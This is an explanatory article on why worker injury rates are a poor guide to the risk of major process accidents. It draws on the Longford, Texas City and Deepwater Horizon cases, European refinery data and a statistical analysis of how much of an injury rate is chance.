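# Process safety and personal safety: what worker injury rates do and do not show about the risk of a major accident

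## Two kinds of hazard and the numbers used to track them

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials, such as oil refineries, chemical works and gas plants. Personal safety, or occupational safety, means protecting individual workers from hazards such as falls, crushing, electrocution and vehicle accidents. Personal safety is much easier to measure because injuries happen far more often than explosions. For decades many companies used injury counts to measure safety in general. That practice drew heavy criticism after March 2005, when explosions killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery, where the recorded injury rate was about a third of the industry average.

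The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, locates the difference in the hazards. Process hazards come from the processing that a plant does: toxic or flammable material escapes, and the result may wreck equipment and kill many people at once. Personal hazards affect individuals and may have little to do with what the plant makes. (Outside the United States some companies call process safety "asset integrity" or "technical integrity".)

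Neither the victim's job nor the type of injury is enough to tell which kind of safety failed. The 15 people killed at Texas City were all workers, but theirs were process safety deaths. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez, 2011) lists burns as personal safety incidents, along with slips, trips and cuts, which is right for a burn from a hot pipe. But a burn from a cloud of petrol vapour that catches fire is a process safety injury, even if only one person is hurt and the wound looks the same.

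One piece of equipment can present both hazards. A distillation column is a tall steel vessel that separates a heated liquid into lighter and heavier parts. An operator climbing the ladder on its side to check a gauge might miss a rung and break an ankle. The fall would be the same if the column were empty or full of water, and at worst it would kill one person. A better ladder, dry rungs and decent boots would help prevent it.

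Now suppose that operators are starting up the same column and pump liquid in while the bottom outlet is shut. The level rises past the range of the gauge until the column is full, and pressure forces liquid out through the relief valves and up a vent. It falls as a flammable mist that spreads until a running engine ignites it, which could kill everyone nearby. The danger depends on gauges, alarms, valves, start-up procedures and where the company has put its offices, not on boots or ladders.

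The Energy Institute's *Occupational safety vs. process safety* (2011) makes the same point using the example of a ship. A campaign to tidy the decks may nearly eliminate cuts and bruises and prevent some deaths from similar causes. But it doesn't change how the crew navigates or stores explosive cargo, and whether the ship stays afloat depends on those.

### Barriers, and why major accidents are rare

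A major accident is a fire, explosion, toxic release or similar event that can cause many deaths or very large damage. At a process plant, it usually begins with a loss of containment, an unplanned escape of material from the pipe, tank or vessel meant to hold it. Most losses of containment stay small, such as a dripping valve that someone notices and a fitter tightens. Barriers prevent these losses or keep them small. A barrier is any equipment, procedure or action meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident or to limit the harm.

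For the overfilled column to turn into a major accident, most of the following has to go wrong:

1. The operators pump in more than they let out, and do not see it on the level gauge.
2. The high-level alarm stays silent, or nobody acts on it.
3. The automatic trip, which should cut off the feed, does not work, or someone has bypassed it.
4. The relief valves discharge to the open air because the plant has no closed system to catch the liquid.
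5. The vapour finds something to ignite it before it disperses.
6. People are close enough to be in the fire or the blast.

In an invented example, operators at a plant with no closed relief system lose track of the liquid level once a year. The alarm fails one time in ten and the trip one time in a hundred. If liquid escapes, it has a one in ten chance of igniting with people nearby. Together, these figures imply that the plant has to rely on its trip once in ten years, has a large release once in 1,000 years, and has a major accident once in 10,000 years. A manager could spend a whole career there without seeing a release.

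If the trip breaks and no one tests it, a large release becomes a once-in-ten-years event and a major accident a once-in-a-century event, so the danger is a hundred times greater. Yet about nine years out of ten would still pass with no large release, and alarms and ladder accidents would happen about as often as before.

The multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is optimistic. If the same overstretched maintenance crew looks after the gauge, the alarm and the trip, all three may be out of order on the same day for the same reason. The chance of all three failing together is then much higher than the product of their separate chances. Engineers often picture barriers as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up, and a common cause can line up several holes at once.

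A precursor is an event or condition that could have led to a major accident had further barriers failed. In the example, an operator losing track of the level is a precursor, and so is a dead trip, and so is a release that drifts away without igniting. Hopkins separates the practical uses of such events. Some, such as leaks, may be frequent enough at one site to make a rate that managers can follow over time. Others are odd and ill-defined, and managers should investigate them even though there is nothing to plot on a chart. (Safety specialists also dispute which of these measures to call "leading" and which "lagging", which Hopkins thinks matters little.)

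Major accidents are too rare at any one site to produce a meaningful rate. Hopkins describes a "zoom effect" with death rates. A yearly death rate is a sensible number for a whole industry, and perhaps for a very large company, and a regulator can try to reduce it. But a single site may have no deaths for many years. The zero then gives little information, and when a death does occur, one case cannot show that safety has got worse. Catastrophes are rarer still, so managers who want a number that changes from year to year have to count something more frequent, and injuries are the obvious choice.

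### The recordable and lost-time injury rates

The usual number is the total recordable injury rate, or TRIR. An injury is recordable under US rules if it is work-related and involves medical treatment beyond first aid, loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. Work-related illnesses that meet the same test count too. The formula is

TRIR = (number of recordable cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

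The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a company with 3 recordable cases in 350,000 hours, which has a rate of 3 × 200,000 / 350,000, or 1.71. For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a rate of 2.3 for all US private industry in 2025.

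The lost-time injury rate uses the same arithmetic but counts only injuries that keep the worker off work for at least a day or shift. Some organisations calculate it per million hours instead of per 200,000, so anyone comparing two figures has to check the base. For example, the Flight Safety Foundation (1998) cited a study in which airline baggage handlers suffered 41.5 lost-time back injuries per million hours, which is equivalent to 8.3 per 200,000 hours.

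The nearest official US equivalent is the rate of cases with days away from work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives as 0.8 per 100 full-time workers in 2025. Of the 2.4 million recordable cases that year, about 840,000 involved days away and another 560,000 or so involved a transfer or restricted duties. In the other million or so, the worker needed treatment or met one of the other tests but continued their normal work. Someone who sprains a wrist and spends the week on light duties counts toward the recordable rate but not the days-away rate.

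Neither rate reflects how bad an accident was or could have been. As Hallowell and colleagues point out, a finger that needs four stitches counts as much as a death, and a near miss that could have killed someone does not count at all. The official US figures leave out deaths altogether, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes only nonfatal cases and publishes fatal injuries in a separate census. An explosion that killed ten people and injured nobody else would not raise a rate calculated that way.

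A release that hurts nobody does not change the injury rate, however the company treats deaths. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, asks plant workers to imagine several tons of flammable material escaping and catching fire with no one in the area. The company might have to report an environmental release or a financial loss, but its injury rate would stay the same (CCPS, 2014).

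Despite these limits, the TRIR is used far beyond the safety department. Hallowell and colleagues say that no other safety measure is as widely used, and that companies report it, compare themselves with competitors on it and use it to evaluate managers. Boards and executives watch it partly because insurers, investors and clients do. It can affect what insurers charge for workers' compensation cover, and investors may look at it. Clients use it to choose contractors. A refinery that needs scaffolding, for example, may ask bidders for their TRIRs before it looks at their prices. Researchers also rely on it. Hallowell and colleagues admit that they used it several times in earlier work to judge which safety practices are effective.

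Regulators use injury figures to decide where to send inspectors. In 2007 Don Holmstrom, an investigator at the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), said that the federal workplace regulator OSHA concentrated on sites with high injury rates. He considered this work important but thought it took attention away from less frequent catastrophes, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Employers had to file their 2024 injury records with OSHA by March 2025, and Mondaq's *OSHA's 2024 ITA Data* says the more detailed filings help the agency target inspections.

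An injury rate is a reasonable measure for many of these purposes. An insurer that pays for broken ankles, for example, has good reason to ask how many of a company's workers break them. The rate becomes misleading when a director or an inspector reads it as a sign that the column will not overflow.

### Airlines and baggage handlers

Hopkins remarks that nobody in aviation would judge how well an airline manages air safety by its lost-time injury rate. Airline staff are often injured. Britain's Health and Safety Executive estimated in *Manual handling risks during baggage handling on the ramp* (2010) that baggage handlers suffer lifting and carrying injuries at about five times the average rate for all industries. The US air transport sector as a whole had 6.5 recordable cases per 100 full-time workers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Transportation* page. The table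 compares that rate with other US figures for the same year. The refinery figure comes from the American Petroleum Institute's *Workplace Safety Report*, a trade association's compilation that draws on the Bureau's data.

| Sector (US, 2024) | Recordable cases per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Air transportation | 6.5 |
| Manufacturing | 2.7 |
| All private industry | 2.3 |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.7 |
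| Petroleum refining | 0.4 |
| Finance and insurance | 0.3 |

By this measure, airline staff were injured about sixteen times as often as refinery staff, and refineries ranked just above banks and insurers. That may be a fair description of injuries at work, but it makes no sense as a ranking of catastrophe risk, because a bank, unlike a refinery, has nothing on the premises that could destroy the building.

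Aviation measures flight safety by counting accidents to aircraft and dividing by the number of flights. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Only eight killed anyone, and most of the others seriously damaged an aircraft. The most common types were tail strikes, landing gear events, runway excursions and ground damage. Worker injury rates are instead divided by hours worked, which makes sense for a strained back because each hour of lifting is another chance to strain it. Aviation uses flights because the chance of a crash grows with their number.

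Fatal airline crashes are so rare that even worldwide rates vary widely from year to year. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025. Its measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, which it attributes to a small number of fatal accidents. Nearly 40 million flights a year are too few to keep this measure stable, so a single refinery with a handful of columns cannot get a useful rate from its own explosions.

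Airlines may find the distinction between personal and process safety easier because the two kinds of hazard mostly affect different people. Baggage handlers hurt their backs on the ground, while most of those who die in a crash are passengers. At a refinery, the same operator could fall off a ladder or be standing next to a column when it overflows, so it is natural to assume that a company that protects her from falls is also protecting her from overflows.

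Injury rates may give some indication of the risk of a major accident, but sources disagree. EHS Today's *CSB* article quotes Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB during the Texas City investigation, as saying that injury rates reflect the safety of individuals on the shop floor and give no indication "whatsoever" of rising risk within a facility. CCPS allows for more of a connection, because safety culture and discipline in following procedures affect both kinds of safety. A rising injury rate is therefore a reason to worry about the process too, but a low rate does not prove that the process is safe. If CCPS is right, a rise in injuries is stronger evidence about the risk of an explosion than a fall is. This does not settle whether a board whose injury rate has just halved has any reason to think an explosion has become less likely, or how strong that reason would be.

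## Three disasters at sites with good injury records

People who argue that few injuries do not mean a low risk of explosion often cite three accidents: the explosions at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, in 1998 and BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, and the blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in 2010. All three sites had good injury records, and people at each site knew before the accident that something had gone wrong in the process.

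### Longford, 1998

The Longford site, in the state of Victoria, treated gas and oil from offshore fields. One of its plants removed heavier hydrocarbons from the gas by absorbing them into an oil. Pumps circulated this oil, which also heated some of the equipment. On 25 September 1998 the pumps stopped, and the operators took hours to restart them. Without the hot oil, a heat exchanger (a steel vessel in which one stream warms another) became so cold that frost formed on it.

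Steel becomes brittle at that temperature. When the operators restarted the flow of hot oil, the sudden heating stressed the cold metal and the exchanger broke open. A cloud of vapour drifted to fired heaters and ignited. The explosion and fire killed two workers and injured eight, and much of Victoria had no gas for about two weeks.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins, who wrote a book about the accident, calls the plant's lost-time injury rate "impeccable" but says Esso was managing its major hazards quite poorly. He gives the example of an unusual cold-temperature incident that happened at the plant before the explosion and that nobody treated as a warning.

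The injury rate did not reflect this incident because nobody is hurt when a vessel gets too cold and then warms up again. But the incident could have prompted an engineer to ask how cold the equipment could get and what the steel could withstand. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident found that Esso had planned a systematic hazard study of that part of the plant but never carried it out, so nobody had examined the question systematically.

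### Texas City, 2005

The column at Texas City overflowed much like the one in the earlier example. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of the accident, based on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

The column was a 170-foot tower in a unit that made components for petrol, and operators were restarting it after maintenance. They had reported several faults. The level transmitter, which sends the liquid level to the control room, was inaccurate. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of residue. A pressure control valve did not move. Supervisors put off repairing the transmitter until after the start-up because the schedule left too little time. On 22 March technicians began testing the critical alarms, but a supervisor told them there was no time for more checks.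 The supervisor then initialled the checks as complete.

BP also had a formal review for start-ups of this kind, but nobody carried it out. The review required managers to confirm that the equipment worked and that everyone who did not need to be nearby had left.

The transmitter measured only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower. The written procedure called for filling to the middle of that span. Operators usually went higher, because the level tended to drop later in the start-up and losing the flow from the bottom could damage the furnace. Early on 23 March the night crew filled the tower until the display read 99 per cent. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but a separate backup alarm did not. The liquid was at about 13 feet, four feet above the top of the transmitter's range.

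The night crew then paused the start-up. The operator who had filled the tower left about an hour before the shift ended, and the logbook had a single vague line about the work. At a meeting that morning, managers agreed not to start this section because they believed the storage tanks for its product were full, but nobody told the operators about the decision. The day crew resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m.

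The control board operator believed he was not supposed to send product to storage, so he kept the valve at the bottom of the tower shut. Liquid went in at 20,000 barrels a day and almost none came out, but a faulty flow reading showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving. The only supervisor familiar with the unit left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency. The tower had no automatic trip to cut off the feed. The table compares the liquid level displayed in the control room with the level investigators later calculated.

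| Time | Displayed level (feet) | Calculated level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 | 140 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 | 158 |

The displayed level fell while the tower filled. By then liquid completely covered the transmitter, whose reading depended on the liquid's density, and the liquid became less dense as the furnace heated it. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal to him.

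At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew thought overheating was the cause and vented some gas. The operator was also worried that nothing was leaving the tower, so he began to open the bottom valve. Liquid started to flow out at 12:59, but at first this made matters worse, because the hot liquid passed through an exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, which heated the tower further. The tower's contents neared boiling point and swelled, and at about 1:14 they spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves.

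The relief valves opened for six minutes and sent roughly 52,000 gallons of liquid into a drum with a 113-foot stack. The design dated from the 1950s, and the stack vented to the open air instead of to a flare that would burn off the vapour. The drum filled up, and about 7,600 gallons shot out of the top and evaporated as it fell. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum most likely ignited the vapour cloud. The explosion, at 1:20, killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum, and injured 180 people. None of the contractors working nearby was involved in the start-up.

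Texas City's recordable injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's visiting chief executive for refining and marketing that the rate was the "best ever". On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery wrote in a summary for supervisors that safety performance so far that year might also be the best ever.

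The record looks much worse if one counts deaths separately. Accidents at the refinery had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years, three of them in 2004. A site where three workers die in a year can still have a low recordable rate because deaths are few compared with cuts and sprains. BP included deaths in its rate, unlike the official statistics, but counted each as only one case. At a site with 2,000 full-time workers, who together work about 4,000,000 hours a year, three deaths would add 0.15 to the rate per 200,000 hours.

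The true injury rate may also have been higher than the recorded one. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences, and employees told consultants that they felt blamed when they got hurt. Neither account shows how many injuries went unrecorded.

### Who saw the warnings at Texas City

Operators had seen the tower overfill before. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the level went above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups over the previous five years, and in nearly half it stayed there for more than an hour. The operators did not report this, and managers did not review the data stored on the control computer.

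The stack had also released flammable material eight times before. Three do not appear in any BP database. Staff logged the other five as environmental releases, and the company investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

Elsewhere in the refinery the signs were more obvious. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. An inspector had recommended examining that piping the year before, but nobody had done it. In September 2004 hot water and steam burned three workers who were opening a pipe, and two of them died. Losses of containment rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The 2004 figure is nearly twelve a week, which is enough to track a trend. BP collected these numbers but did not use them to manage the refinery.

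Senior people knew the refinery was in trouble. In August 2004 its process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of process safety losses at BP's refineries that year, or $136 million. A presentation to BP's refining leaders the next month put the site in the high-risk category. Early in 2005 managers received the results of a survey of 1,080 employees by Telos, a consultancy. The consultants described an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and said workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. In February the site's health and safety manager wrote in an email that the refinery was on the verge of "something bigger happening".

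Some of this information was lost as it was reported up the company. The refining and marketing division's report for 2004 to BP's group chief executive described real advances in safety performance but did not mention the three major incidents or three deaths at Texas City.

One piece of evidence connects the injury rate to a decision. BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but had not done so because the injury rate had improved. Without that statement, one could argue that BP's managers liked the low rate but would have acted in the same way without it. With it, there is good reason to think that the number did harm, although nobody can know whether the intervention would have prevented the explosion. (Budget cuts and bonuses pushed in the same direction.)

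Three of BP's senior process safety engineers had already warned, in a 2004 article, that measures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. The article was about a fire and two serious upsets in 2000 at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City.

### What the Baker Panel and the Chemical Safety Board concluded

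Texas City had two more serious incidents in the summer of 2005. On 17 August the CSB urged BP to commission an independent panel to examine the safety culture of its North American refineries and how the company oversaw them. BP agreed and in October announced the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker. In the panel's charter, BP instructed it not to duplicate the CSB's search for the causes of the explosion. The panel instead studied all five of BP's US refineries, using site visits, interviews, a workforce survey and reviews by technical consultants.

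The panel's main finding on injury rates was that BP had mistaken their improvement for a sign that process safety was acceptable. This mistake, together with a weak understanding of process safety, gave the company false confidence that it was dealing with the risk. The panel said that BP had emphasised personal safety and achieved significant gains there, but had not given process safety the same emphasis.

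The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report two months after the panel's. One of its key organisational findings was that reliance on the low injury rate had failed to give a true picture of process safety or of the safety culture. Among many other causes, the CSB also blamed broken instruments, poor training, the position of the trailers, and fatigue among operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. In the CSB's account, the low injury rate had an indirect role in the overfilling of the tower, in that it helps to explain why people with the power to intervene did not do so.

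The CSB found a similar weakness in the regulator. In 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report on the explosion, OSHA observed that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing, measured by the usual injury rates, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities. Yet between 1995 and March 2005 federal OSHA made no planned, comprehensive process safety inspections of oil refineries, and state agencies made only six.

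The CSB issued 26 recommendations to BP, OSHA, industry bodies and others. By April 2025 it had closed 25 of them, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025).

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Three years after those reports, BP was involved in another disaster. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that the drilling contractor Transocean operated for BP, was finishing a well called Macondo in the Gulf of Mexico. Drillers keep oil and gas down by filling a well with a dense fluid, called mud, whose weight balances the pressure in the rock. The crew had pumped cement to the bottom to seal the well and was preparing to leave it for later production.

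The cement did not hold. A pressure test on 20 April showed signs of this, but the people running it decided the well had passed. The crew then replaced much of the mud with seawater, which is lighter, and oil and gas began to rise. By the time the crew reacted, mud and gas were pouring onto the rig, and the gas exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have closed the well, failed to seal it. Eleven workers died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for almost three months.

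The rig had gone seven years without a lost-time injury. EHS Today reported from a CSB hearing in July 2012 that BP and Transocean officials had flown out on the day of the blowout, partly to commend the crew for this record. At the hearing, CSB investigator Cheryl MacKenzie spoke of an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, where the contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating their own injury record.

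The coincidence of a celebration and an accident on the same day is weak evidence. Sites that go years without an injury hold lunches and receive congratulatory visits, so it is not very surprising that an accident would happen on the day of one of these events. The coincidence would mean more if the celebrations had distracted managers from the tower or the well, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

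The more useful warning came in March 2010, when the same well had a kick, an unexpected flow of oil or gas into the well that can lead to a blowout. The crew was slow to notice it, and nobody needed time off work because of it. SHP's *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (2012) includes among the CSB's preliminary findings that the companies had not acted on what they learned from a kick shortly before the explosion. So both the crew and those who reviewed the event had seen a small version of what happened in April.

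The CSB's investigators also found that BP and Transocean relied heavily on the crew to respond quickly and correctly by hand if the well began to flow. The investigators did not consider this a reliable safeguard, and a slow response to a kick is direct evidence that it is not. The companies' safety documents covered topics such as working at height at length but did not cover major accidents enough.

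These findings deserve some caution because they were preliminary and the CSB presented them at a hearing on whether the offshore industry needed process safety indicators, which it had first recommended after Texas City. Its investigators thought a robust set of indicators might have revealed many of the problems before the explosion. That seems plausible for the unheeded kick, but it is less clear that any indicator would have changed how the crew read a pressure test on the last day. BP's vice president said that executives held back from intervening at Texas City because the injury record was good. No one in these accounts says the same of this explosion, so the case against the injury rate is weaker here.

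### What the cases leave out

Carolyn Merritt, the CSB's former head, said "we only investigate facilities that have already blown up". Kamalick quotes her in *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety*, where her point is that other agencies have to find failures before they kill people. Investigating only after accidents also creates a problem for anyone who tries to learn about injury rates from the investigations. Investigators went to Longford, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon because of the accidents, not because the sites had good injury records. Later writers picked out these three because the injury records contrasted so strikingly with the accidents.

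Cases chosen like this can refute the claim that a site with an excellent injury record must be safe from a major accident, because one counterexample is enough. They can't show how often sites with good records are at high risk of one, or whether their risk is higher or lower than at sites with bad records.

Three disasters at sites with good injury records do not establish whether injury rates help predict disasters. Suppose that 800 plants have good injury records and 200 have bad ones, and that eight plants in each group have a disaster over ten years. A plant with a bad record is then four times as likely to have one (4 per cent against 1 per cent), so the injury rate is a fairly useful warning, even though half the disasters happen at plants with good records. If instead 16 plants with good records and four with bad records have disasters, the chance is 2 per cent in both groups and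 the injury rate is useless as a warning. Three disasters at plants with good records could occur in either case, so telling the cases apart would require data on the plants that had no disaster and on the disasters at plants with bad records.

Two weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Federal investigators later found that the operator had left accidents out of the figures it filed with the regulator. Because the reported injury rate was falsely low, the case cannot show whether an accurate rate would have given warning. It is a reason to check the figures, and it differs from Longford, where the record was both good and honest.

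The process-side warnings have a selection problem too. After an explosion, investigators search years of records for warning signs, and at a large refinery they will find some. Most plants that have a fire or an odd cold spell do not later explode. It is easy to exaggerate how clearly the signs pointed to disaster at the time, especially for a single event such as the one at Longford. Texas City is less open to this objection because several of the warnings there included comparisons or predictions written down before the explosion. The site accounted for nearly all of BP's refinery process losses in 2004, and its own health and safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a prediction that someone was likely to be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months.

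The Baker Panel partly avoided the selection problem by examining four BP refineries besides Texas City, where the explosion happened. It found significant problems with process safety culture at all five, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks, although some refineries were much better than others. The combination of poor process safety and improving injury figures at BP was therefore not limited to Texas City. But the panel was set up because of the explosion and examined only one company's refineries, so its findings do not show how common the combination is elsewhere.

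## Why an injury rate carries little information about rare accidents

A refinery's injury rate gives very little warning of an explosion. Injuries from process events, such as releases of dangerous material, count towards the rate, but they make up only a few per cent of the total, and chance alone changes the total by more than that from one year to the next.

### How few injuries come from process events

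Concawe, the European refiners' body, collects safety figures from companies with more than 94 per cent of the refining capacity in the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Since 2019 companies have been able to record which lost-workday injuries and deaths came from a Tier 1 process event, the most serious class of release in the industry's usual scheme. *European downstream oil industry safety performance* (Banner and Davidson, 2022) links 17 of the 513 lost-workday injuries in 2021 to such events, or 3 per cent, up from 1 per cent in 2019 and 2020. The next three annual editions (Banner and Davidson, 2023, 2024, 2025) give similar shares.

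| Year | Lost-workday injuries | Of which from Tier 1 events | Deaths | Of which from Tier 1 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 513 | 17 (3%) | 6 | 3 |
| 2022 | 568 | 12 (2%) | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 655 | 14 (2%) | 7 | 3 |
| 2024 | 572 | 18 (3%) | 8 | 5 |

If process events had hurt twice as many people in 2021, those injuries would have risen from 17 to 34 and the total from 513 to 530, a rise of 3 per cent. Someone watching only the total would have had to notice that rise and guess where it came from.

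Ordinary injuries vary by much more than this. Slips and trips, the largest category, rose from 154 in 2022 to 216 in 2023. The increase of 62 was more than four times the number of injuries that Tier 1 events caused in 2023. Slips and trips made up 30 per cent of lost-workday injuries in 2024, so a company with that mix could cut its injury rate by 15 per cent by halving them, without any change to its columns or relief valves.

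Deaths have a very different make-up. Over the four years Tier 1 events caused 61 of 2,308 lost-workday injuries, which is under 3 per cent, but 13 of 32 deaths, which is 41 per cent. The second figure is shaky because one explosion in 2024 accounts for five of the 13. Still, oil and gas production has a similar pattern. HSE Review's *Explosion fire or burns leading cause of oil gas fatalities* (2025) reports that explosions, fires and burns killed 13 people in five incidents at the member companies of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers in 2024, or 41 per cent of all their deaths. (Not every burn is a process safety injury, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.)

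Other rare hazards also have little effect on the total. In 2023, confined spaces, such as the inside of a tank, accounted for one of the European companies' 655 lost-workday injuries and three of their seven deaths. All three deaths involved nitrogen, which gives no warning and injures few people without killing them. Banner and Davidson saw no direct correlation between the categories that caused injuries and those that caused deaths from 2014 to 2023.

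The 3 per cent share is based on totals that include tanker drivers and petrol station staff, whose work has little to do with refining. For refining alone, the share is 3 to 5 per cent. The share may also be too low, because it depends on companies linking injuries to releases. They attributed no lesser injuries to the next class of release, Tier 2, in 2021, 2023 or 2024, although the 2024 events in that class included 18 fires and six explosions. Perhaps nobody needed a doctor after any of these events, but some companies may also have left the field blank.

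Even a perfect injury count would miss most of the danger, because most serious releases hurt nobody badly enough to keep them off work. Of the 287 Tier 1 events in the four years, only 56 led to a lost-workday injury or a death. The other four-fifths did not affect the lost-time rate, and neither does a safety trip that has stopped working. So the danger at a plant can double without doubling even the injuries caused by the process, which are a small part of the count.

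In 2024, the lost-workday injury rate fell from 1.10 to 0.98 per million hours. Tier 1 events fell by 18 per cent, and the refineries' combined rate of Tier 1 and Tier 2 events was the lowest in ten years. In the same year, an explosion during tanker loading killed five contractors, and the number of deaths was the third highest of the decade. A director who judged 2024 by its injury rate would have considered it a good year, though one year is too little evidence to condemn either measure.

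### How much of an injury rate is chance

The usual mathematical model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. It applies when events happen independently of each other and at a steady average rate. If a company averages one injury a year, it will not have exactly one every year. In about 37 per cent of years it will have none, in another 37 per cent it will have one, in 18 per cent two, in 6 per cent three, and in the remaining 2 per cent four or more. Nothing about the company's safety has to change for this to happen. In general, if the average is m, the chance of exactly k injuries is

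P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

and the standard deviation, the typical distance between a year's count and the average, is the square root of m. A company that expects 100 injuries will typically be off by 10, or 10 per cent. A company that expects four will typically be off by two, or 50 per cent.

Managers know the injury count and want to know the true rate behind it. Hallowell and colleagues consider a company with one injury in 200,000 hours, a recorded rate of 1.0. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced this count, runs from 0.18 to 5.66. The company's true rate might be lower than the average American bank's or nearly as high as the average airline's.

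They used the Wilson interval, a shortcut that they say comes within 1 per cent of more laborious methods. That is not true for a count this small. An exact calculation gives 0.03 to 5.57, so the lower end is more uncertain than they claim. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate will have doubled, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

More hours make the interval narrower, but slowly. The table uses the study's intervals for a recorded rate of 1.0.

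| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Injuries | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.18 to 5.66 |
| 1 million | 500 | 5 | 0.43 to 2.34 |
| 5 million | 2,500 | 25 | 0.68 to 1.48 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 50 | 0.76 to 1.32 |
| 50 million | 25,000 | 250 | 0.88 to 1.13 |

A company would need about 300 million hours of work to state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. Companies often report the rate to two decimal places, a precision that would require about 30 billion hours by the same calculation.

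The study also compares two invented contractors. One has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and the other has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. If both had the same true rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five, yet a client might well prefer the second contractor.

### Looking for a 3 per cent rise

The two problems are worse in combination. If process events cause 3 per cent of injuries, and the number of these injuries doubles while other injuries stay constant, the total rises by only 3 per cent. It would take a large number of injuries to detect that change.

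Let N be the number of injuries expected before the change. In an equally long period afterwards the expected number is 1.03N, so the gap between them is 0.03N. Chance also affects both counts, and the standard deviation of the gap is √(N + 1.03N), or √(2.03N). Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, in a test that looks for change in either direction, and ask for an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change. To meet both conditions the gap has to be 2.80 standard deviations:

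0.03N = 2.80 × √(2.03N)

N = 2.80² × 2.03 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 17,700

That means 17,700 injuries before the change and slightly more after it. At a rate of 1 injury per 200,000 hours, each period would have to cover about 3.5 billion hours of work. A site with 2,000 full-time workers would need almost 900 years for each period.

Even whole industries would need years of records. The European companies had 572 lost-workday injuries in 2024, so each period would have to last about 31 years. If process events cause 5 per cent of injuries, as they may at refineries alone, about 6,400 injuries per period would be enough, but the refineries had 331 in 2024 and would need more than 19 years to reach that number. The oil and gas producers' association covers far more work, with 4,159 million hours in 2024 and 0.81 recordable injuries per million hours, according to JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture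 as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025). If process events caused 3 per cent of injuries there as well, its members would have to pool more than five years of records from before the change and as many from after it.

At a rate of 1.0, the site with 2,000 workers would average 20 injuries a year, 0.6 of them from process events. Under the same conditions, a change from one year to the next would be reliably detectable only if the total rose to about 42. If process events caused the whole increase, they would have to injure nearly 40 times as many people as before, which would be obvious without a statistical test.

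Suppose a site's injury rate halves, with the count falling from 20 to 10. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the board has some reason to think the site has become safer for people on ladders and wet floors. The drop is almost no evidence that the process has become safer, because nearly all of the ten injuries avoided would have been ordinary ones. The board could still argue that the same good management reduced both risks, but it would need other evidence for that.

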